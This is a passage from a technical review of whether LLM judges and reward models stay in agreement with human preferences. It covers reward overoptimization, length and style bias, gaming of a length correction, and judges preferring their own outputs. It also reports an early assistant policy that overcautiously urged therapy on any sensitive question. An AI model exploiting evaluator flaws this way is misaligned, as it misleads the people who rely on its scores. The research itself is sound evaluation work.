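| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
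| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best policy is 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56% against it. These policies are much closer together than the systems in most judge validations, and the bottom four are too close to rank from the votes.

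The best predictor of a policy's Arena score was its reward model's pairwise accuracy on the human votes, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77. How well the reward model ranked the 20 public models barely predicted the score. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy is more informative because it measures each preference separately. Errors that cancel out in a ranking still put wrong labels in DPO's training set. A judge that compares finished models well could therefore still be unsuitable for training a new one.

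Frick and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in areas such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy on this test predicted the human ranking, but less well than accuracy on human votes. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories predicted the ranking better than its average performance, with the correlation rising to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Scores on RewardBench, then the established reward-model benchmark, correlated negatively with the human ranking.

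Nine policies are too few for firm conclusions. With that sample, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was the highest correlation among many combinations of metric and category. A measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of 0.6. The study also covers only one base model and one round of DPO, and none of the nine training judges was a prompted LLM. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO, which overoptimizes more readily, may require different properties in a reward model.

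### Five judges in 2026

The problem persists with more recent judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) preregistered a test of the common claim that judges disagree with people on single items but still rank systems alike. They had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by nine systems from 2025, and counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer whichever order the two were shown in. They predicted a median Kendall correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Kendall's correlation is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

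| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall correlation | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim removed human ties but kept the judges' ties, which made up 12% to 22% of their verdicts. These ties don't affect the rankings in the same way, because each tie counts as half a win for each side.

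Some errors favored particular systems. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's three systems, which human voters had placed last, about 25 points higher than the voters did. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Arena, which runs the voting site, reported a similar tendency in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026). It found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

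Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reproduce the human preference between two systems, using the 23 pairs where the human win rate was at least 10 points from even. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of those pairs, in many cases fewer than the number of human votes needed. Luna failed on 16 pairs and Opus on 8, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, because averaging removes a judge's noise but not its bias.

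Checking one judge against another helped only when one of them was bad. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions were right. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of the seven wrong ones but left conclusions on only 8 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on one. Without human votes, a researcher can't tell whether two judges that agree are both right or both wrong.

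The study is small, and much of the range in its results comes from Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off. That setting can't fully explain Luna's result, since Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two best judges. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing part of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Rankings of nine systems are also coarse. A simulation that kept each judge's agreement rate but placed its errors at random produced correlations compatible with all five observed ones. The differences by provider are better evidence of bias than the rankings are.

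### Length

Length bias is the best-documented example of a judge error that favors some policies over others, and preference optimization makes it larger by lengthening answers. In AlpacaFarm, the average answer grew from 278 characters for SFT 10k to 570 for best-of-16, and answers lengthened under both human and simulated feedback. If a judge favors long answers more than people do, it will overrate the trained policy more than the starting one.

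AlpacaEval, a benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score is sensitive to verbosity. Asking the baseline model itself to be concise reduced its win rate from 50% to 23%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64%.

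Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m) = σ( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ )

The first term is the difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b. The second is the effect of length, where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes this effect level off as the difference grows. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After the fit, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions, which still gives 50% for a model compared with itself.

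With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 42% to 52% under the same concise and detailed prompts. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for that increase is 0.07, so the evidence that the correction improves ranking agreement is suggestive. There is much stronger evidence that it makes the score harder to inflate.

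Despite the 0.94 correlation, there were large errors for individual policies. Before the correction for length, a Mistral policy trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 had a win rate of 35%, compared with 16% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral policy's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, both were at 30%, with GPT-4 marginally ahead. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers, though it doesn't prove that they were.

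The correction can be gamed. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones intact, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects in the fit reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

People like long answers too. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did, and AlpacaEval originally left length uncontrolled for this reason. A preference for length that the judge and voters share equally causes no disagreement between them, but the judge's ranking is distorted if its preference is stronger than theirs. If greater length adds 5 points to a policy's win rate with people and 15 points with the judge, a policy that people prefer 45% of the time is one the judge prefers 55% of the time. Removing the entire length effect from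 the judge's scores could overcorrect, since human votes would still reflect a preference for length. The higher correlation with Arena after the correction suggests that, for this judge, the excess preference for length was a bigger problem than overcorrection.

Current judges may have less verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them, and recommends that validation studies stop prioritizing it under standard pairwise rubrics. The result is encouraging for ordinary comparisons, but the study used a single rubric. It also doesn't establish how judges behave with a policy after thousands of training steps have reinforced whatever a particular judge overrates.

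### Style

Tone, formatting and apparent thoroughness can still affect a judge's ranking after controlling for length. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues studied these effects in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) using Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

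Taken alone, this correlation is weak evidence that style drives the verdicts. A judge that has already decided which answer is better may give it high marks for style as a consequence. An experiment by the same researchers is more convincing. They took the answers of their top-scoring model, a DPO policy, altered them in one respect at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of benchmark score |
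|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized an irritating tone far more than a serious factual error. But people didn't rate the altered answers, and voters might also reject sarcasm nearly every time and miss a single wrong fact. The experiment therefore shows the judge's preferences, but not that people's preferences differ.

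Feuer and colleagues also compared three fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO. The judge's scores rose by 4.6, 8.1 and 22.8 points, while accuracy on world-knowledge tests fell by between 1 and 1.8 points. Changes in instruction following were small, and safety improved clearly only in the model whose score rose by 22.8 points. Most of the apparent gain from DPO therefore didn't show up on tests with fixed answers. Some of it could still be real, since people may prefer the new answers for reasons that such tests don't measure.

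Human votes only loosely follow benchmarks with fixed answers. Across eight leading models, Chatbot Arena scores correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. The LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with the same benchmarks, and at 0.81 with the human votes. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they fit the evidence on length that people and model judges both favor polished presentation, and that this judge favored it more than people did.

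Some larger judges may now agree with people less than smaller ones do. In Han and Kim's results, the larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small one did. One possible explanation they offer is that larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but their data can't test this.

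## Does the reward model used in training keep agreeing with people?

The reward model keeps agreeing with people only up to a point. When people rated policies at several stages of optimization, they preferred moderately optimized outputs to the starting policy's, but by less than the reward model predicted. For the most heavily optimized policies in one early experiment, the reward model's predictions rose while people liked the outputs less. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs does little to predict this divergence.

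### Summaries optimized at several strengths

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO summarizers against rm3, an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, to find out how far they could optimize against it before its scores became useless. They varied the KL penalty so that the policies ranged from lightly to heavily optimized. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

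The reward model also scores both summaries in each comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a predicted chance of winning. Each policy therefore has a predicted win rate and an actual one, based on the labelers' choices. With light optimization, labelers found that the summaries improved. With more optimization, the actual win rate fell below the prediction, and eventually the two became anti-correlated.

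"Anti-correlated" describes the ranking of whole policies here: beyond some point, people liked policies with higher predicted win rates less. The reward model may still have agreed with people on most pairs of summaries from the same policy. On pairs from a policy at 14 nats, a later reward model still matched labelers more often than chance. But agreement on pairs that compare a policy's summary with a reference must fall sharply if the predicted and actual win rates differ enough. If a reward model picks the policy's summary on 95% of posts and people pick it on 20%, they can agree on at most 25% of the pairs, half the rate expected from flipping a coin.

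Stiennon and colleagues show these results in a graph and give the KL of only one policy in the text, at 250 nats. Nearly all of that policy's summaries follow one template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues call these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still convey the rough gist of the post.

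A KL of 250 nats is far beyond the 14 and 18 nats of the paper's two final policies. Labelers preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, so optimization to that distance did not ruin the summaries. But the final policies were trained with a newer reward model, rm4, which had learned from different summaries than the earlier one.

The training data for rm3 contained about 47,000 human comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them involved a PPO policy, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its starting point. The furthest best-of-n policy in the data was at 3.2 nats, so most of the heavily optimized summaries were unlike anything in rm3's training data. Before training rm4, the researchers collected labels on summaries from three policies optimized against rm3, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so the labels covered the KL range of the final policies. This suggests that the point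 where a reward model stops agreeing with people depends on how far its labeled examples extend, as well as on KL. The paper doesn't repeat the PPO series with rm4, which would have tested this idea.

### Four Elo curves from one training run

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared predicted and actual preference for a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant at Anthropic. About once a week, they retrained their reward model, which they call a preference model, on human comparisons that included replies from their latest policies. They did this to add high-scoring replies, which had been too rare in the earlier training data.

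The researchers saved snapshots of a policy during its RLHF run and had crowdworkers compare them. Each worker held a conversation with two snapshots at once. At every turn, both snapshots replied and the worker chose one reply. They discarded turns on which the worker was unsure.

Bai and colleagues used the crowdworkers' choices to calculate Elo scores, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Elo and reward scores use the same formula, so a one-point lead in reward equals about 174 Elo points. When they converted the preference model's scores to Elo, the predicted Elo was significantly higher than the Elo from the crowdworkers' choices.

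They suspected three causes. First, during training the policy wrote only the final reply in conversations produced by other models, while in the crowdworkers' tests the snapshots wrote every reply. Second, score differences may not add up. If snapshot A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C, which can be wrong even if its 88% predictions for A over B and B over C are right. Third, the preference model may have overrated the policy's replies relative to human judgments.

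To separate these causes, they calculated Elo in four ways:

| Elo curve | Conversations | Source of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out training prompts | Preference model's average score |
| Mean score | Crowdworkers' conversations | Preference model's average score |
| Model ranking | Crowdworkers' conversations | Preference model's choice at each turn |
| Crowdworker preferences | Crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers' choice at each turn |

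Each curve differs from the one above it in only one way. The naive prediction and the mean score use the same judge and scoring method, so any gap between them comes from the change of conversations.

Comparing the mean-score and model-ranking curves helps distinguish inflated scores from wrong rankings. Suppose the preference model gives a newer snapshot's reply a ten-point lead when people's choices would justify a one-point lead. The average score is inflated, but the model has still chosen the reply people prefer. Calculating Elo from the model's choices ignores the size of the lead, so the model-ranking curve would be closer to the crowdworkers' curve than the mean-score curve is. If the model instead chooses the newer reply where people choose the older one, ignoring the size of the lead doesn't correct the error, and the model-ranking curve stays too high.

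Bai and colleagues found no significant difference between using the model's scores and using its choices, so exaggerated leads in the scores were not the main cause of the discrepancy. The switch from training prompts to crowdworkers' conversations mattered much more and explained a significant proportion of the gap. That part of the discrepancy isn't evidence of disagreement, because a judge that agreed with people about every conversation would also produce it if the policy had improved more on the training prompts than in the crowdworkers' conversations.

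The rest of the gap is between the preference model's choices and the crowdworkers' choices on the same conversations. Part of it could come from noise in the human choices rather than real disagreement about which reply is better. Suppose most people would favor the newer snapshot's reply on 70% of turns, and each worker sides with the majority 80% of the time. The newer snapshot then wins 62% of the workers' choices (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), a lead of about 85 Elo points. A judge that always sided with the majority would pick the newer snapshot 70% of the time, a lead of about 147 points. The judge would seem to overrate the newer snapshot by 62 points even though it made no errors. Collecting several human votes per turn would show how much of the gap comes from this noise.

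The outcome was milder than in the summarization experiment, since Bai and colleagues describe an overestimate rather than a reversal. They also let the policy move further from its starting point than most RLHF runs with a strong penalty would. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, and they report that KL typically stayed below 100 nats, where the penalty takes at most 0.1 points off the reward. They don't give the KL for each snapshot in this comparison, so the result doesn't show how agreement changes between, say, 20 and 80 nats. The preference model was also about 40 times the size of rm3 and had fresher labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and fresher labels.

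Whether a reward model agrees with people also depends on what the people were asked. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that policies often gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. They attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A simple refusal already earns a high harmlessness score. Preference models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance at predicting human choices about the other. A reward model could therefore keep agreeing with people about which reply is safer while becoming bad at predicting which reply they would want.

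### Best-of-n answers

Human ratings of best-of-n cover a much shorter range of KL and are more reassuring. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers judge summaries selected from as many as 2,048 candidates, which is at most 6.6 nats of KL by the usual formula. They compared selection by three reward models with selection by ROUGE, an automatic metric of word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

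Bai and colleagues tested best-of-n on an earlier 52-billion-parameter model, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates per prompt. Elo scores based on crowdworkers' preferences were clearly higher with more candidates. The KL divergence of the 64-candidate policy is 3.2 nats by the usual formula, but Bai and colleagues give it as 4.2 because they use log 64.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. Their best model learned to imitate human demonstrations, and a reward model then selected the best of n sampled answers. People preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These win rates show that selecting answers with a reward model can please people, but they come from one strength of optimization, so they don't show when further optimization would stop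 helping.

### Why test accuracy gives little warning

Developers usually check a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of a fixed set of test pairs on which it agrees with the labels. A flaw that is too rare in those pairs to affect accuracy can still dominate a policy's outputs after the policy is optimized against the reward model.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's outputs contains a phrase that people dislike but the reward model scores highest. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs include such an output, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a test with 1,000 pairs couldn't detect. Best-of-64 would pick an output with the phrase on about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on about 63%. Reinforcement learning could make the phrase appear in every output with a KL divergence from the starting policy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is well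 within the range of ordinary RLHF.

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar flaw when they tested their final reward models on artificial summaries. They took reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the irrelevant question 66% of the time, while the larger one preferred it only about 26% of the time. The overoptimized summaries at 250 nats mostly end with a plea for help, which looks like an extreme form of the same error. The resemblance is only suggestive, because that policy had trained against the earlier rm3 and the researchers didn't test the connection.

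In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy it will produce. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They optimized policies against each reward model using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty.

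They scored the result by how much of the possible gain a policy had achieved:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold score, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, π₀ is the starting policy, and π* is a policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings. A value of 1 means optimizing against the proxy worked as well as optimizing against the gold model, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

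A proxy's accuracy on the RewardBench test pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The Kendall correlations were 0.66 and 0.47. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.47 means that the more accurate of two proxies produced the better PPO policy about 73% of the time. Proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

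How well accuracy on a test set predicted the result of optimization depended partly on how good the test outputs were. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the test pairs compared middling outputs with poor ones, and for PPO when they compared good outputs with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes more aggressively and pushes outputs toward the top of the gold ranking, so the proxy has to rank those outputs correctly. Taking the test outputs from the model they would later optimize did not consistently make accuracy more predictive.

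These experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so the correlations don't measure agreement with people. The errors were also unusually simple. Flipped labels made ten otherwise similar reward models more or less noisy, whereas real reward models may all overrate some feature that people don't value. The closest evidence from human raters is the correlation of up to 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found for their nine DPO policies. That is similar to the best-of-n figure here, but it came from a single round of DPO.

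Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 public reward models and mathematics problems, which allowed them to use correct answers as a standard alongside a gold reward model. For each of 500 problems, a policy wrote 1,024 answers. They tracked the proxy and true scores as best-of-n selection grew stronger, up to 5.9 nats, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

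γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

where x is the square root of KL, f the fitted curve of the true score and g that of the proxy score. A γ of 0 means that the curves coincide. They then built 16 kinds of test set and checked how well a reward model's result on each predicted its γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the test result accounts for, with correct answers as the standard. The two columns are for two different policies.

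| Better answers in the test | Worse answers in the test | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human-written solution | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
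| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench's mathematics section uses the design in the top row, and readers can learn almost nothing about overoptimization from its results. One reason is that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell the two groups apart without checking the mathematics. The best designs use several answers from many models, which gives a reward model more ways to fail. In the last row, the reward model gets credit only if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one.

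These results show that accuracy predicts so little partly because the test set is poor, and that a better one can help a great deal. They don't show that the same designs would work for summaries or conversation, where no answer key exists and people disagree about quality. Even in mathematics, the test that best predicted γ wasn't the best predictor of how PPO policies performed. One design had an r² of almost 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict γ, because the training algorithm and its settings also affect how a policy turns out.

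## Does agreement fall because the judge fails or because the comparisons get harder?

In the one experiment that allows a direct check, agreement between a reward model and human labelers was about 7 points lower on an RLHF policy's summaries than on a supervised policy's, and agreement between labelers was about 10 points lower. This suggests that the comparisons got harder and that the reward model was no worse at judging them. However, the human figure is imprecise, and the policy was only 14 nats from its starting point.

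### Pairs from a single policy

When a study pairs a good policy's outputs with a bad one's, a judge can agree with human raters just by recognizing the better policy. To rule this out, Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs in which the same policy wrote both summaries, at temperature 0.7, for two supervised policies and their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy. The RLHF policy was trained against the 6.7B reward model. The 1.3B reward model wasn't used to train that policy but had learned from the same human labels.

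| Agreement with a labeler (± one standard error) | 1.3B supervised policy | 6.7B supervised policy | 6.7B RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |
| Summary length | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |

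The larger reward model stays within about 2 points of the human ceiling on all three policies, and the smaller one stays about 3 points below it. If either model had got worse while people kept agreeing with each other, its gap to the ceiling would have widened.

The error bars allow other readings. A 95% interval is about twice as wide as the ranges in the table, so the labelers' true rate of agreement on the RLHF pairs could be from 49% to 72%. Their standard error of 5.9 points implies that only about 70 of those pairs had two labels, while the reward model's figure is based on more than 500. Between the 6.7B supervised policy and the RLHF policy, the larger reward model's agreement clearly fell, by 3 to 12 points. The labelers' agreement could have fallen by as much as 23 points or risen by as much as 2. On the RLHF pairs, the reward model could be up to 10 points worse than a second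 labeler or up to 14 points better.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared the judges with the majority vote of several labelers, but they had such votes for only about 20 of the RLHF pairs, too few to settle much. Both reward models agreed with the majority on 75% of those pairs, and choosing by summary length agreed on 80%.

### How harder pairs lower agreement

Agreement can fall a long way without any mistake by the judge. Take again a judge that always picks the output most people prefer. If the pairs go from splitting people 80/20 to splitting them 70/30, its agreement with one rater falls by 10 points, and so does the raters' agreement with each other:

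| How each pair splits people | Two raters agree | The majority's choice matches one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 90.5% | 95% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 80% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80/20 split corresponds to a quality gap of 1.39 points and a 70/30 split to a gap of 0.85. To move the split from 80/20 to 70/30, training only has to make two samples from the same policy about 40% closer in quality. RLHF could plausibly do this, because it moves a policy toward the kinds of output its reward model scores highly and so makes its outputs more alike.

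Stiennon and colleagues found that people had the most trouble comparing two high-temperature samples from the same RLHF policy. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers on about 65% of these pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other about as often. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from details that one reader noticed and another missed, rather than from differences in taste.

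### How much of the fall harder pairs explain

The labelers' own agreement gives a rough estimate of how far each judge's agreement should have fallen. Let d be the distance of the human split from 50/50 (0.3 for an 80/20 split), and let b be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the majority's choice. If every pair is equally close,

agreement between two raters = 0.5 + 2d²

agreement between judge and rater = 0.5 + (2b − 1)d

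Between the 6.7B supervised policy and the RLHF policy, the labelers' lead over 50% halved, from 20.8 points to 10.4. Their lead depends on d², so d itself fell by only 29%. A judge whose b stayed the same should therefore also lose 29% of its lead:

| Judge | Supervised pairs, observed | RLHF pairs, expected | RLHF pairs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 64% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 62% | 57.4% |
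| ROUGE | 56.9% | 55% | 49.9% |
| Summary length | 56.9% | 55% | 55.8% |

Harder pairs account for nearly all of the larger reward model's fall in agreement. The smaller one fell about 5 points further than expected, but this may also be due to closer pairs, because the same noise in a judge's scores reverses more verdicts when the outputs are closer in quality. If the smaller model's noise stayed constant and its choices followed a Bradley–Terry curve, it would agree with human raters 58% or 59% of the time, close to the observed 57.4%. The two reward models also agreed with each other less often on the RLHF pairs (71% compared with 79%), as they would if the scores had moved closer together.

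ROUGE is the best candidate for a real failure. Harder pairs pull a judge's agreement toward 50%, but a judge that is right more often than wrong should stay a little above that. After allowing for noise, ROUGE's expected agreement is about 53%. The observed 49.9% is about one and a half standard errors lower, which is weak evidence of failure. These estimates also assume that all pairs are equally close, and they depend on the labelers' 60.4%, which comes from only about 70 pairs.

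### Why matching the human rate isn't enough

A judge can match the human ceiling and still make many errors that people don't. When two raters pick different outputs, a judge that can't declare a tie will agree with exactly one of them, even if it chooses at random. Its average agreement with the raters on those pairs is therefore 50%, while their agreement with each other is zero. With enough such pairs, a poor judge will agree with the raters about as often as they agree with each other.

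Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, showed this with a simulated random labeler and then with real judges. One test used MNLI, a dataset in which five people label whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole dataset, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label and the human majority, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, alpha was 0.83 between the model and the human majority and 1.00 among the people. On the most divisive items, it was 0.37 and 0.04 respectively. They found the same pattern when they compared GPT-4's preferences between MT-Bench chatbot answers with human preferences.

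The larger reward model agrees with labelers on 62.3% of the RLHF pairs, and labelers agree with each other on 60.4%. If those figures are right, two labelers disagree on 39.6% of the pairs, and any judge gets half credit for those. To reach 62.3% overall, the reward model has to match the labelers on about 70% of the pairs where they agree. The same calculation for the 6.7B supervised policy gives 78%. The reward model's shortfall on clearer pairs is therefore larger than its overall rate suggests, and it may have grown between the supervised policy and the RLHF policy.

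But a pair can be hard even when two raters agree on it, since both can happen to pick the minority's choice. On pairs where two raters agree, a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches them 94% of the time if the pairs split people 80/20, and 84% if they split them 70/30. A fall in agreement from 78% to 70% could therefore still be due to harder pairs. Using only pairs on which five raters are unanimous nearly removes the problem, because the same judge would match them on about 99% of pairs or more in both cases.

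Two studies support the view that judges and people have trouble with the same items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and LLM judges did much better on turns where more of the people agreed. On unanimous turns, the judge scored 0.93 when it gave a yes-or-no verdict but only 0.63 when it used a graded scale, so human disagreement does not explain all of its errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 LLMs with people on text-labeling tasks. The models agreed with a held-out person much less often on texts that divided the other people, and they also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The study attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the labeling instructions.

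Neither study used outputs from a policy trained against the judge. Such training can lead to judge errors on pairs that people find easy, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, even if people plainly dislike it. An overoptimized policy would show the opposite pattern, with people agreeing often with each other but seldom with the judge.

### Which outputs are paired

Optimization can raise or lower agreement among human raters, depending on what the policy is compared with. Two outputs from the same policy tend to become more alike during optimization, which makes them harder to compare. If the policy becomes much better or much worse than its starting point, comparing their outputs gets easier. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of DPO, raters agreed with each other more often when one policy was clearly worse. A study that switches from one pairing to the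 other partway through could therefore report a rise or fall in agreement that the judge didn't cause.

Same-policy pairs also hide one of the main errors that overoptimization produces. Suppose a reward model gives 3 extra points to any summary that contains a stock phrase, and the trained policy uses the phrase in every summary. In a same-policy pair, both summaries get the bonus, so it doesn't affect the reward model's choice. The bonus does affect the choice when one of these summaries is paired with a summary from the starting policy, which never uses the phrase. If people would pick the trained policy's summary 20% of the time, an otherwise accurate reward model would predict 83%.

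The same-policy comparison therefore measures how well a judge ranks the outputs of one policy, and could miss a large error about whether training improved that policy. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement figures can't rule out such an error even at 14 nats, which is also far from the overoptimized policy at 250 nats. The reward model had trained on outputs fairly similar to those at 14 nats, since about 8,300 of its roughly 65,000 training comparisons were same-policy pairs from RLHF policies at 9.4 and 19 nats.

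A judge's agreement can change with the mix of easy and hard pairs, even when the judge and the policies stay the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four ordinary answers from Llama models and one deliberately unhelpful answer. GPT-5 ordered pairs of ordinary answers the same way as the reference scores 67.6% of the time, excluding ties. Including pairs with the unhelpful answer raised this to 88.2%.

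The reference scores probably came from a model. Landesberg took them from an earlier project's data, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 as the standard of quality in a very similar benchmark. The figures therefore aren't reliable estimates of agreement with people, but the effect of adding easy pairs doesn't depend on where the labels came from.

### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

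Studies that score single answers often pool all the scores and report one correlation. This can mislead because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 30 to every answer to a hard one. If those scores are close to the average human score for each prompt, the pooled correlation will be high, even though the judge's scores don't show which answer to either prompt is better. Best-of-n selection and RLHF depend on differences between answers to the same prompt.

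In Landesberg's test, the pooled correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered it to 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given. This method found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

A pooled correlation would also be a poor way to detect a failing judge during training. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By these figures, differences within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47, so the correlation would have fallen only to about 0.41 if GPT-5 had lost all ability to tell the answers to a prompt apart.

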